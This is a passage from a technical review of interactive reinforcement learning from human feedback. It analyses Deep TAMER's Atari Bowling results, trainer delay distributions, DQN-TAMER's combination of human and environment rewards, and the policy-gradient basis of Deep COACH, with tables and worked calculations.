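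The Army Research Laboratory announced the result as "superhuman performance". Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, explained that the agents had beaten both their amateur trainers and, on average, an expert player. This is accurate, but the expert was one person, the agents beat that person's average only slightly, and their score was less than 60 per cent of the maximum.

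The original TAMER learned no useful policy in fifteen minutes. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, and they are very likely right, since a weighted sum of pixels represents this game very poorly. However, Deep TAMER also adds a pretrained encoder, a different loss and a feedback replay buffer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. A linear model that used the encoder's 100 numbers as input would have been a more informative baseline, because it would have shown whether a shorter input was enough on its own.

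### The deep reinforcement learning baselines

The other two methods in the comparison, Double DQN and A3C, learned from the game's score without human help. Double DQN is a version of DQN that corrects the original's tendency to overestimate action values. In A3C, many copies of an agent play at the same time and update a shared network. Warnell and colleagues used sixteen copies. Neither method learned anything useful in fifteen minutes, which is unsurprising because both normally train for days.

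The scores of deep reinforcement learning methods after full training make a more serious comparison. Warnell and colleagues write that several recent methods reach between 35 and 70 on Bowling, a range taken from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced A3C. The range covers all the methods in that paper's table, with A3C at the bottom. In these tests, the agent takes over partway through a game that a person has begun. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the scores of random play and of a professional tester under the same conditions.

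| Player | Bowling score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 35.2 |
| A3C, three versions | 35.1 to 41.8 |
| DQN | 41.2 |
| Gorila, a distributed version of DQN | 54.0 |
| DQN with a dueling network | 65.7 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 65.8 |
| Double DQN, tuned | 69.6 |
| Professional tester | 146.5 |

One version of A3C scored 35.1, no better than random play. It had scored 36.2 after one day of training, so the longer run did not help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) converts its scores to a scale on which random play is 0 per cent and the tester's score is 100 per cent. On Bowling, DQN gets 5 per cent and the tuned Double DQN gets 31 per cent.

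The results are much the same when the agents play from the start of the game, as Deep TAMER's did. *Dueling Network Architectures* reports a score of 68.1 for Double DQN. The original DQN scored 42.4, and the 2021 reimplementation in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* scored 57.1, so a difference of ten or fifteen points between two such agents may mean very little. None of them reached 90, the most a player can score without ever clearing the pins.

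Warnell and colleagues think the baselines failed because the game gives rewards so rarely. Another possible cause is reward clipping. DQN counts every positive reward as 1, whatever its size, so that the same settings work for many games. In Bowling, this could make a throw that hits three pins worth as much as a strike. Hester and colleagues blamed clipping for many of DQN's losses to human players, and replaced each positive reward r with log(1 + r), which keeps large rewards larger than small ones. An agent they trained with this reward but without demonstrations scored 71.0 on Bowling, hardly more than Double DQN with clipping. Clipping is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, and Warnell and colleagues' explanation seems more likely.

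The same paper includes a method closer to Deep TAMER, because it also learns from a few minutes of a person's time. Hester and colleagues trained one network to copy the player's choices in the five recorded games, which amount to about eleven minutes of play. Their main method, DQfD, started from the recordings and then practised for up to 200 million steps, using the game's score as well.

| Method | Human input | Practice with the game's score | Bowling score |
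|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN with improvements | None | Yes | 71.0 |
| Pure imitation | Five games | No | 92.6 |
| DQfD | Five games | Yes | 97.0 |
| The human player | | | 89 to 149 |

Deep TAMER's average of about 155 is far higher than all three. Warnell and colleagues argue that learning from demonstrations usually limits the agent to the demonstrator's level, and these figures are consistent with that. However, Hester and colleagues used the same settings for 42 games, while Warnell and colleagues only had to make their method work on one, and the people were also different. Still, the gap is large for two methods that each used about 15 minutes of human effort, and it is better evidence for live feedback than A3C's failure.

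### How long trainers take to respond

Warnell and colleagues also separately tested Deep TAMER's assumption about the trainer's delay. Deep TAMER normally gives equal weight to all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds. They compared this with a Gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution, which rises steeply to a peak at 0.28 seconds and then falls more gradually. Knox and Stone had drawn this curve as an example of a delay distribution, and supported their assumptions about delay with a psychological study of how quickly people respond in visual searches.

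Nine people trained agents with the uniform distribution and eight with the Gamma distribution. The uniform distribution produced better agents.

The weights suggest why. Under this Gamma distribution, the probability of a delay longer than t seconds is

(1 + t/0.28) e^(−t/0.28)

For t = 2 this is 0.6 per cent. The uniform distribution puts (4 − 2)/(4 − 0.2), or 53 per cent, of its weight beyond two seconds. If a trainer waits two to four seconds to see how many pins fall, the Gamma distribution gives almost no weight to the throw she is judging. The table shows the weight each distribution gives to one 0.05-second time step.

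| Time between the step and the key press | Uniform | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.013 | 0.053 |
| 1 second | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 2 seconds | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 3 seconds | 0.013 | 0.00004 |

Suppose a trainer presses a key to praise a throw three seconds after the ball leaves the bowler's hand. The Gamma distribution gives a step half a second before the key press over 1,200 times as much weight as the throw, so the agent mostly learns that it was right to do nothing as the pins fell. The uniform distribution gives the throw the same small weight as every other step in the window, and the agent can learn the throw's value from repeated praise.

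The Gamma curve reasonably describes how fast people react to what they see, but a trainer who reacts to the falling pins is judging a decision made a few seconds earlier. The right delay distribution therefore depends on the task as well as the person. In Mountain Car, where a bad move is visible at once, Knox and Stone assumed delays of no more than 0.6 seconds.

The test doesn't show that all delays are equally likely. If trainers gave five to ten signals per throw, some must have been about the bowler's position, unless people pressed the key repeatedly when the pins fell to show how pleased or annoyed they were. A signal about position can come quickly, so the Gamma distribution would suit it better. A curve with one peak for quick reactions and another at around three seconds might have fit the delays better than either the uniform or the Gamma distribution. The groups were also small,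 and trainers differ in skill.

Warnell and colleagues in one place give the lower limit of the uniform distribution as 0.28 seconds instead of 0.2. They may have mistakenly copied 0.28 from the Gamma distribution, which has it as a parameter. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because a limit of 0.28 would put 54 per cent of the weight beyond two seconds instead of 53.

### Fifteen minutes against fifty million steps

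Warnell and colleagues write that Double DQN and A3C fail at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million training steps, while a Deep TAMER session lasts 18,000 steps. The table converts these figures to time at Deep TAMER's speed of twenty steps a second.

| | Steps | Time at 20 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| One Deep TAMER session | 18,000 | 15 minutes |
| The session and the practice before it | 30,000 | 25 minutes |
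| Deep reinforcement learning, lower figure | 50 million | 29 days |
| Deep reinforcement learning, upper figure | 100 million | 58 days |

By this count, the baselines used about 2,800 to 5,600 times as much experience as Deep TAMER. This ratio is hard to interpret as a difference in learning speed, because the baselines never reached Deep TAMER's score. Even with all that experience, these two algorithms did worse than an agent that a person had trained for fifteen minutes.

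The count also leaves out the encoder's pretraining and the trainers' ten minutes of practice, but neither changes the comparison much. Even if the encoder had needed a million screens, Deep TAMER would still have used only about a fiftieth of the baselines' lower figure, and the practice adds even less. The practice did teach the trainers how the agent responds to feedback, however, so the result applies to people who have already had one try and is weak evidence about a complete beginner's first session.

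Counting steps also ignores the information the trainer adds, which is a much bigger omission because the method is designed to use that information. The trainer knows before the session starts that the aim is to knock down pins, that the bowler's position matters, and that only a single spin can change the ball's path once it is rolling. Double DQN has to learn all of this from changes in the score. The trainer can also praise the bowler for moving to a good spot before the throw, but the game never rewards this. The trainer gives five to ten signals per throw, so the agent gets feedback several times as often as it would from the score.

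That person's time is harder to obtain than simulated experience. An Atari emulator can run many times faster than the original console, and A3C runs several games at once, so the 29 days measure how much the agent plays, and training takes far less time. The one-day version of A3C trained for 96 times as long as a Deep TAMER session, far less than 2,800 times. Someone who only wants a good Bowling agent may care more about whether to pay for a day of computing or for half an hour of a person's attention. Vernon Lawhern, one of Deep TAMER's developers, acknowledged in Conant's article that having a human constantly teach an AI is infeasible in most situations.

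The step count matters much more for robots. A physical robot can't run faster than real time, so 50 million steps would take the full 29 days, plus any time for repairs. Warnell and colleagues had this kind of use in mind, and their comparison is the right one for it. But they made the comparison in a video game, where nothing breaks and the agent can restart immediately.

### Why Bowling

Warnell and colleagues chose Bowling because the best deep reinforcement learning methods did badly at it. Conant described the experiment as a first step and wrote that the researchers wanted to try other video games and simulations next. Bowling is a sensible choice for showing that a trainer can provide something the score does not, but it also shows the baselines at their worst. *Dueling Network Architectures* reports that in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, DQN scored 385.5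 against the professional tester's 30.5. A trainer with fifteen minutes would have had little chance of matching DQN there.

Bowling also suits Deep TAMER because the only decisions that matter in each turn are where to stand, when to throw, and whether and when to spin the ball. Every turn begins with the same ten pins in the same place, so an agent that finds one routine for getting a strike can repeat it and win. This is much easier than learning to respond to a changing situation. The long waits give the trainer time to think, whereas in many Atari games the trainer would have to make a judgement every second.

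Above all, a throw in Atari Bowling is easy to judge. Conant compares this to basketball, where a fan who can't make a three-point shot can still tell whether someone else is good at it. Bowling is even easier to judge, since the trainer only has to count pins. This explains how trainers could produce agents that played better than the trainers themselves. The result may not carry over to tasks where a good move is as hard to recognise as to make. For example, a weak chess player could do little to improve a stronger program by pressing "good" and "bad" while it played.

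### How later agents score

By May 2018, three months after Deep TAMER appeared at AAAI, another method had outscored the professional tester. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) combined large-scale deep reinforcement learning with human demonstrations, and its agent scored 178.3 on Bowling. A related agent without demonstrations scored 30.2. The agents also differed in other ways, but the size of the gap supports the idea that the hard part of Bowling is finding a good throw, and that the agent can improve from the score alone once a person has shown it good throws.

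Agents trained without human help soon scored higher. MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions, scored 260.1 in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The same paper reports 219.5 for R2D2, an agent with a memory, and 18.0 for Ape-X, which is below random play. Agent57, which adjusts how much it explores as it learns, scored 251.2 in *Agent57* (2020). A variant of R2D2 in that paper averaged 161.8 with a standard deviation of 99.8. This wide spread suggests that some training runs found a good throw and others never did.

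These agents trained on very large amounts of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports Agent57's score at two points in training and introduces MEME, a descendant that learns from much less play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* gives scores for its own agent, Dreamer, and for MuZero and PPO, a widely used general method. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) adds scores for DQN, its successor Rainbow, and BTR, a more recent agent designed to train on a desktop computer. Researchers usually measure training in video frames. Agents typically hold each action for four frames, so 200 million frames is about 50 million decisions.

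| Agent | Video frames of training | Bowling score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 30 |
| BTR with added memory | 200 million | 31 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 43 |
| BTR | 200 million | 47 |
| PPO | 200 million | 118 |
| MuZero | 200 million | 133 |
| Dreamer | 200 million | 250 |
| MEME | 200 million | 262 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 |

The scores are not strictly comparable. In the 2025 paper, for example, the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. But the differences are too large for this to explain. At sixty frames a second, 200 million frames is 39 days of play, and Agent57's 90 billion frames is about 48 years. After its first billion frames, or more than six months of play, Agent57 was still hardly better than random.

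Warnell and colleagues' remark that deep reinforcement learning fails at Bowling is therefore out of date. The best agents now score about 100 points more than Deep TAMER did, without a human trainer. But Bowling is still difficult for many newer methods. BTR, for example, scores less than Double DQN did in 2015. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested two general-purpose agents on 57 Atari games, and they scored 22.5 and 24.1 on Bowling, about the same as random play.

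The claim about the amount of experience has held up better. Dreamer and MEME are the only agents in the table to beat Deep TAMER's 155 within 200 million frames. They presumably passed that score before the end of training, but in total they had about 2,800 times as many decisions to learn from as Deep TAMER. Agents trained on less data have not done well. SimPLe, an early method designed for small amounts of data, scored 30 in the MuZero paper's table. MR.Q, the agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), normally trains on Atari games for 2.5 million steps. It scored about 50 on Bowling in tests that removed or changed one component at a time, and its best variant reached 81.

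The most interesting comparison would be with the most sample-efficient agents of 2026, but their usual benchmark, Atari 100K, does not include Bowling. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the benchmark's 26 games. Agents get 100,000 steps in each game, a little under two hours of play. New methods still use the same set, including the one in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026). A run on Bowling with the same limit would give an agent between five and six times as many steps as a Deep TAMER session, and would be a much fairer test of what the trainer adds than the comparison with A3C.

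## DQN-TAMER and feedback that is late, patchy or stops

A Deep TAMER agent learns only from its trainer's feedback and does not use any score the task supplies. When the trainer leaves, the agent can keep replaying stored signals, but it learns nothing new. Fifteen minutes of training was enough in Bowling. In a task that takes longer, the trainer may well give up before the agent performs well, even though the agent could still learn from the environment reward if it used it.

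In *DQN-TAMER* (October 2018), Riku Arakawa and four colleagues at the University of Tokyo and the company Preferred Networks built an agent with two networks. One learns from the environment reward, as in DQN, and the other learns from the trainer's feedback, as in Deep TAMER. The agent uses both networks to choose each action. The agents in the paper received a position on a small grid or a list of the squares around them, rather than the pixels used in DQN and Deep TAMER.

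### Five properties of real feedback

Arakawa and colleagues objected that some earlier experiments assumed an ideal trainer, who gives exact numerical scores immediately, at every step, for as long as the agent needs them. They listed five ways in which real feedback differs.

| Property | Their name for it | How they reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Only good or bad | Binary | Every signal is +1 or −1 |
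| Late | Delay | The signal arrives up to two steps after the action |
| Irregular | Stochasticity | The trainer responds to each step with a fixed probability |
| Ending early | Unsustainability | The signals stop partway through training |
| Read from natural reactions | Natural reaction | A program interprets the trainer's face, sometimes wrongly |

By their count, none of nine earlier studies had dealt with all five. They credited Deep TAMER with the first three.

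There is good evidence that feedback ends early. In the experiment behind *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. Their feedback increased at first, then dropped sharply.

The case for binary signals is weaker. Arakawa and colleagues chose them because people find it difficult to give fine-grained scores, and because a simple good or bad signal lets ordinary people train an agent as well as experts. But the museum data suggest that reducing feedback to two values loses useful information. The museum researchers retrained agents on the recorded sessions, once with signals of varying strength, computed from the key presses and their timing, and once with only the plus or minus sign. Both sets of agents got worse in the middle of training, when the visitors moved on to teaching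 complicated moves, but only the agents trained with varying strengths recovered.

### Two networks and one choice

The first network estimates the action value Q̂(s,a), the environment reward that the agent can expect in the long run. The other is the human reward model Ĥ(s,a). They learn separately, each from its own data, and meet only when the agent picks an action:

action = the a with the largest α_q Q̂(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

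The two weights, α_q and α_h, set how much the agent relies on each source. Both start at 1. On every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the state, computes the weighted sum for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum. Now and then it takes a random action instead. The chance of this starts at 30 per cent and falls to 10 per cent over the first 200 steps.
2. It multiplies α_h by 0.9999.
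3. If a signal has arrived, it stores the signal with the recent steps and updates Ĥ on them.
4. At regular intervals, it updates Q̂ from the environment reward, and Ĥ again from the stored signals.

With α_h at zero, only Q̂ counts and the agent is an ordinary DQN. With α_q at zero, only Ĥ counts and it is Deep TAMER. The decay in step 2 therefore moves the agent gradually from a mixture of the two towards DQN. After n steps the trainer's weight is 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches one half when

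n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 6,931

It falls to a tenth after about 23,000 steps and a hundredth after about 46,000.

The trainer is meant to guide the agent's early exploration, and the environment reward is meant to eventually determine its behaviour. How soon this shift happens depends on the length of an episode, which is one attempt at the task. In Arakawa and colleagues' maze, an episode could take from 5 steps to the limit of 1,000, and in several tests the trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes.

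| Average steps per episode | Trainer's weight after 30 episodes | After 175 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | Practically 0 |

An agent that learns quickly finishes its episodes quickly, so it keeps most of the trainer's influence long after she leaves. A slow learner loses that influence sooner, although it probably needs it more.

The same weights also have different effects in different tasks. In the maze, the agent loses 0.01 points per step. Moving away from the goal wastes two steps, one out and one back, so the true action values of a good and a bad move may differ by only about 0.02, ignoring discounting. The trainer's signals for those moves are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If Ĥ predicts them accurately, Q̂ can't change which move the agent chooses until α_h falls below 0.01, some 46,000 steps into training. In the taxi task described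 below, the agent loses a whole point per step, so Q̂ can have a comparable influence to Ĥ from the start. In the maze, Q̂ may therefore have affected the agents' choices mainly where Ĥ predicted similar feedback for the available moves.

### Steering the choice or changing the reward

An agent could use the trainer's signals more simply, by adding them to the environment reward and running ordinary DQN on the total. This is a form of reward shaping. DQN then moves its estimate for each action towards

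r + f + γ max Q̂(s′,a′)

where r is the environment reward, f is the trainer's signal, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. In DQN-TAMER, the target has no f in it.

Reward shaping adds human feedback to the reward the agent tries to maximize. DQN then propagates that feedback to earlier actions along with the environment reward, and reducing its weight later doesn't remove it from the values already learned. A DQN-TAMER agent keeps a separate estimate of the environment reward, Q̂. Bad feedback can send the agent to the wrong places for a while, but it doesn't change what Q̂ is meant to estimate.

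The idea of steering the choice was several years old by then. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, had compared four ways of combining a human reward model with an ordinary learner, on Mountain Car and on a task where a cart must balance a pole:

- adding Ĥ to the environment reward (reward shaping)
- adding Ĥ to the action value both when choosing an action and when learning
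- adding Ĥ to the action value only when choosing (action biasing)
- letting Ĥ choose the action outright some of the time (control sharing)

The last two did best on both tasks. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task, even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects the choice of action and the less it interferes with learning values. Poole and Lee accurately classify DQN-TAMER as action biasing with Deep TAMER's model. The DQN-TAMER paper doesn't cite the 2012 paper.

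Knox and Stone also faded the trainer out more carefully. Their agent recorded which kinds of state had recently received feedback. Ĥ had a strong influence in similar states and a weak one elsewhere, and its influence faded only while the trainer was not training, so she could step in late. In DQN-TAMER, the trainer's weight depends only on the step count, so a trainer who came back after 40,000 steps would have a weight of 0.018 and little effect, however good her advice. But Knox and Stone tested their scheme in only three runs per condition, with one of the two researchers as the trainer.

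Reward shaping has not gone away. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, went back to adding the person's signal to the environment reward.

### A maze, a taxi and simulated trainers

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN, DQN with reward shaping, Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER on two small grid tasks. A program simulated the human trainer.

The maze was an eight-by-eight grid with some walls, and the agent started five squares from the goal. It could move north, east, south or west. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for every other step, so a perfect run of five moves scored 0.96. In one version the agent observed its coordinates, such as (6, 5). In a harder version it observed only whether each of the eight squares around it was a wall or a space, so two places can look identical but need opposite moves.

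In the taxi task, the agent had to pick up a passenger at one of four places on a five-by-five grid and deliver them to another. It lost 1 point for each step and 10 for a pickup or drop-off in the wrong place, and gained 20 for a correct delivery. The agent knew its coordinates and whether the passenger was on board. This task is harder because the right direction changes once the passenger gets in.

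The simulated trainer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to its target and −1 otherwise. In the taxi task, the target was first the passenger and then the destination. The trainer measured closeness by Manhattan distance, the number of squares across plus the number up or down. This measure ignores walls, so the trainer would punish an agent for stepping back to get around one. An agent that followed only this feedback could get stuck in a dead end, while the environment reward would still favour the way out.

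In the tests with delay, the signal came in the same step with probability 0.3, one step later with probability 0.6, and two steps later with probability 0.1. The learning methods weren't given these probabilities. Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER treated the three delays as equally likely, so they gave each of the last three steps an importance weight of one third.

Arakawa and colleagues ran each test 30 times, three times from each of ten starting set-ups, and averaged the results after discarding the extremes. They published learning curves without a table of scores, so the findings are mostly about which method came out ahead:

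- Without delay, DQN with reward shaping beat plain DQN. With delay, the advantage disappeared and the two performed about equally.
- DQN-TAMER kept its advantage when the signals were late.
- Less frequent signals hurt the methods that used them, and Deep TAMER suffered most.
- When the signals ended after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER did best in both versions of the maze and in the taxi task. Deep TAMER stopped improving.

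A shorter workshop version of *DQN-TAMER* from 2019 tests several of these difficulties together. The agent saw only the neighbouring squares, and the trainer gave delayed feedback on just 20 per cent of its steps, only for the first 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER still did better than DQN and Deep TAMER, including after the feedback stopped.

The result for reward shaping is useful, but Arakawa and colleagues overstate it early in the paper, where they write that delayed feedback can have a "totally 'negative'" effect on an agent that ignores the delay. Their own curves show that such an agent only loses the benefit of the feedback and performs at the level of plain DQN.

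It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the delay itself. The shaped DQN credited each signal to the step in which it arrived, which was the right step 30 per cent of the time. DQN-TAMER credited it to the last three steps, one of which was right, so its labels were hardly more accurate, at 33 per cent, although the right step always got its signal. But DQN-TAMER also had a model of the trainer, which could predict a signal for steps she had not judged, and it used the predictions to choose actions instead of adding them to the reward. A shaped DQN that used Ĥ's predictions in place of the raw signals would have separated these effects. Knox and Stone's shaping method did use Ĥ, and using Ĥ to choose actions still worked better, so how the two sources are combined probably matters a good deal.

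The simulated delays were also short, averaging 0.8 of a step, whereas Bowling trainers usually responded 40 to 80 steps after a throw. The agents assumed the wrong probabilities for the delays but the right range, so the credit window always included the step that the feedback was about. The tests don't include a case like Warnell and colleagues' failed Gamma distribution, whose weights almost completely missed the true delay.

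Poole and Lee describe the improvement over the other methods as slight and point out how simple the environments were. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 units and no convolutional layers, because there were no images to process. With coordinates as input, the maze has at most 64 states and four actions, so a table of 256 numbers could hold every action value. The experiments test how to combine two kinds of feedback, but not whether the combination works on images. Arakawa and colleagues named "other high-dimensional tasks" as future work in the workshop version.

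### Reading a trainer's face

The only images in the work were of a trainer's face. Arakawa and colleagues built a demonstration in which a GoPiGo3, a small robot car, had to find its way through a physical maze laid out as a grid. A camera filmed the person watching the car, and a convolutional network called MicroExpNet sorted the person's expression into one of eight categories. The system counted "happy" as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. Neutral and surprise had no assigned value. The car's learning method received only the resulting signal, so the agent did not learn its task from pixels.

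The classifier got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, turning praise into criticism or the reverse. Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned to navigate the maze anyway. This is plausible. If the errors are random, the average signal for a good move is

0.85 × (+1) + 0.15 × (−1) = +0.7

and for a bad move it is −0.7. The signals are weaker, but good moves still rank above bad ones once there are enough signals to average. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the classifier reads one person's look of concentration as anger, she will punish the car whenever the maze gets interesting, and more data won't help.

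The evidence for the car is a demonstration video. Arakawa and colleagues don't report how many people trained it, how many episodes it needed, or how it would have done without the face signals. The car used DQN-TAMER, so it could also learn from the environment reward, and we can't tell how much the faces contributed.

The museum study gives a better idea of the difficulty. When tested on people who were not in its training data, its classifier told positive from negative feedback correctly 66 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions. By the calculation above, that leaves an average signal of 0.32 to 0.56. The researchers then trained agents on the classifier's predictions instead of the visitors' recorded key presses. In three of the four conditions, these agents did only a little better than agents trained on random signals. In the fourth, visitors were competing with one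 another, and the researchers had told them that their expressions would help to train the agent, although only their key presses did. Agents trained on the predictions from that condition scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the sign of the actual key presses. Visitors in that condition also moved their faces more, which made their expressions easier to classify.

Such expressions may not be natural reactions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, call the robot car preliminary work. They point out that it translated emotions into signals by a fixed rule that nobody had tuned to the task, and that people in this and similar studies were told to teach with their faces. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a reaction may come well after an event or in anticipation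 of it.

Cui and colleagues therefore tried to learn the translation from data. They paid 17 people according to how well a simulated taxi did and filmed them watching it, without telling them that their reactions would teach anything. A network learned to predict from their faces what had just happened to the taxi. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of which objects were good or bad. It did better than random behaviour in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a correct ranking of the objects. Ranking them was still much simpler than learning a skill, since there were only three kinds of object.

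### What a simulated trainer leaves out

Arakawa and colleagues used a program as the trainer in their main experiments, which let them do many runs under identical conditions. A fair comparison needs this because the results of deep reinforcement learning vary a lot from run to run. Their maze tests of feedback delay and frequency covered four conditions, with 30 runs of each of three feedback-based methods per condition, for a total of 360 training sessions. No person could repeat exactly the same pattern of late and missing feedback in all of them. The program also let them change one property at a time, which is how they found that delay cancels the benefit of reward shaping.

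Many researchers in neighbouring areas make the same choice. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods, published between 2012 and 2024, that learn from people's preferences. Fewer than half had been tested with people other than their own authors. In the 2026 paper's own test with eight people, participants often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that earned about the same task score, which the simulated raters did not do.

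Poole and Lee object that a simulated trainer based on Manhattan distance may not represent a real one. People tend to give more praise than criticism, judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, and change their standards over time. The simulated trainer did none of this. Its feedback could be late or missing, but it always rated a given move the same way.

The bias towards praise could strengthen the case for DQN-TAMER. An agent that steps towards the goal and back gets +1 and −1 from the simulated trainer, so it gains nothing by pacing. A person who praises every step forward but criticises only half of the steps back would give +0.5 per round trip on average. With reward shaping, an agent might then collect more reward by pacing than by reaching the goal, which is worth only 1 point and ends the episode. DQN-TAMER is less prone to this problem because it never adds up predicted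 signals over time.

Changing standards would be a problem for DQN-TAMER. Like Deep TAMER, it assumes that the trainer's opinions are fixed, and the simulated trainer fits that assumption perfectly when the agent knows its coordinates. With trainers like those in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog study, Ĥ would mix early praise with later criticism of the same move, and the agent would keep using that mixture after the trainer left.

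## Deep COACH and feedback as a judgement of the current policy

Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER both assume that a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same throughout training. Deep COACH, which Arumugam and colleagues posted in February 2019, assumes that this opinion changes with the agent's behaviour. It extends COACH, whose developers had found that people judge an action by comparing it with what the agent currently does. Michael Littman of Brown University worked on both COACH and Deep COACH.

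*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the difference in terms of value. TAMER treats a signal as the value of an action under one fixed, ideal policy, while COACH treats it as the action's advantage under whatever policy the agent has now. (D-COACH, a 2018 method that some people also call Deep COACH, is unrelated and learns from corrective advice.)

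### From the policy gradient to a key press

A COACH policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s), which depends on adjustable parameters θ. Policy gradient methods change θ in the direction that most quickly increases the reward the agent can expect. In a single state, that expected value is Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), the average of the action values weighted by how often the agent takes each action. If the action values stay fixed, the gradient is

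Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The two sides are equal because ∇log π = ∇π/π. The right side is more useful because it is an average over the actions the agent takes, so the agent can estimate it by acting. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and the action value determines how far to move. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this result to long sequences of states, where the action values depend on the policy.

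Subtracting V(s) from every action value doesn't change the average. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and so does anything that multiplies all of them equally. The gradient of the expected total reward J is therefore

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) A(s,a)]

where A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage. Ordinary actor-critic methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate the advantage. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place, and her signal f replaces the advantage:

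θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

In Deep COACH, the feedback f is 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for silence. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely.

A signal that depends on the policy can be useful. For example, suppose a state has three actions worth 0, 6 and 9, and the trainer responds to the sign of the advantage.

| Probabilities of the three actions | V(s) | Advantages | Trainer's signals |
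|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5 | −5, +1, +4 | −1, +1, +1 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 7.5 | −7.5, −1.5, +1.5 | −1, −1, +1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 9 | −9, −3, 0 | −1, −1, none |

The trainer first praises the middle action because it is better than the agent's average, and later criticises it because it no longer is. MacGlashan and colleagues make this argument in general terms. A TAMER agent would average the two signals, whereas a COACH agent follows the latest one.

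### What the substitution assumes

The update remains correct if, in each state, the trainer's average signal for an action equals that action's value minus an amount that is the same for all actions. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH then converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. They acknowledge that a trainer can't know the agent's policy exactly without looking inside the agent, and can only estimate it by watching.

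Signals of −1 and 1 also don't show the size of the advantage, so a small mistake gets the same criticism as a disastrous one. The original COACH added up repeated key presses, so trainers could give stronger signals.

MacGlashan and colleagues used a simulated trainer to test how much the type of feedback matters. An agent had to cross an eight-by-five grid without stepping on a row of forbidden cells along the direct route. They compared COACH and TAMER with Q-learning, the older method on which DQN is based, and ran each algorithm with each type of feedback 99 times.

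| What the simulated trainer gave | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Praise for each correct action | Did poorly | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| The exact advantage | Mostly did poorly, and 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

COACH did poorly with the task's own reward because the reward for reaching the goal affected only the last step. When the researchers let each signal also affect earlier steps, COACH learned reasonably well, though more slowly than Q-learning. The results show that each method does best with the type of feedback it was designed for, but they can't show which type people give.

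Discounting causes another problem. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) points out that COACH gives the same weight to an update at the start of an episode as to one ten steps later. If the trainer's signals are immediate rewards, COACH ignores the discount factor γ and maximises the undiscounted total. In the paper's example, going left leads to a total reward of about 14, much of it delayed, while going right gives about 10 straight away. Right is the better choice when γ is below about 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever γ is. The paper's variant, E-COACH, corrects this by multiplying the update at step t by γᵗ.

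Shah and colleagues write that COACH also ends up with a poor policy when the trainer gives 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with their proof for E-COACH, which relies on the trainer's intended policy earning the maximum feedback at every step. That policy would be the best at any discount factor, so ignoring discounting shouldn't matter. They accept that COACH should converge if the signals are true advantages, and they cite evidence that people don't usually give immediate rewards as feedback. The discounting problem is therefore probably minor for human trainers.

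### An encoder and a buffer of short windows

The original COACH used a linear policy. Arumugam and colleagues wanted the agent to learn from raw images and few feedback signals, so they made several additions.

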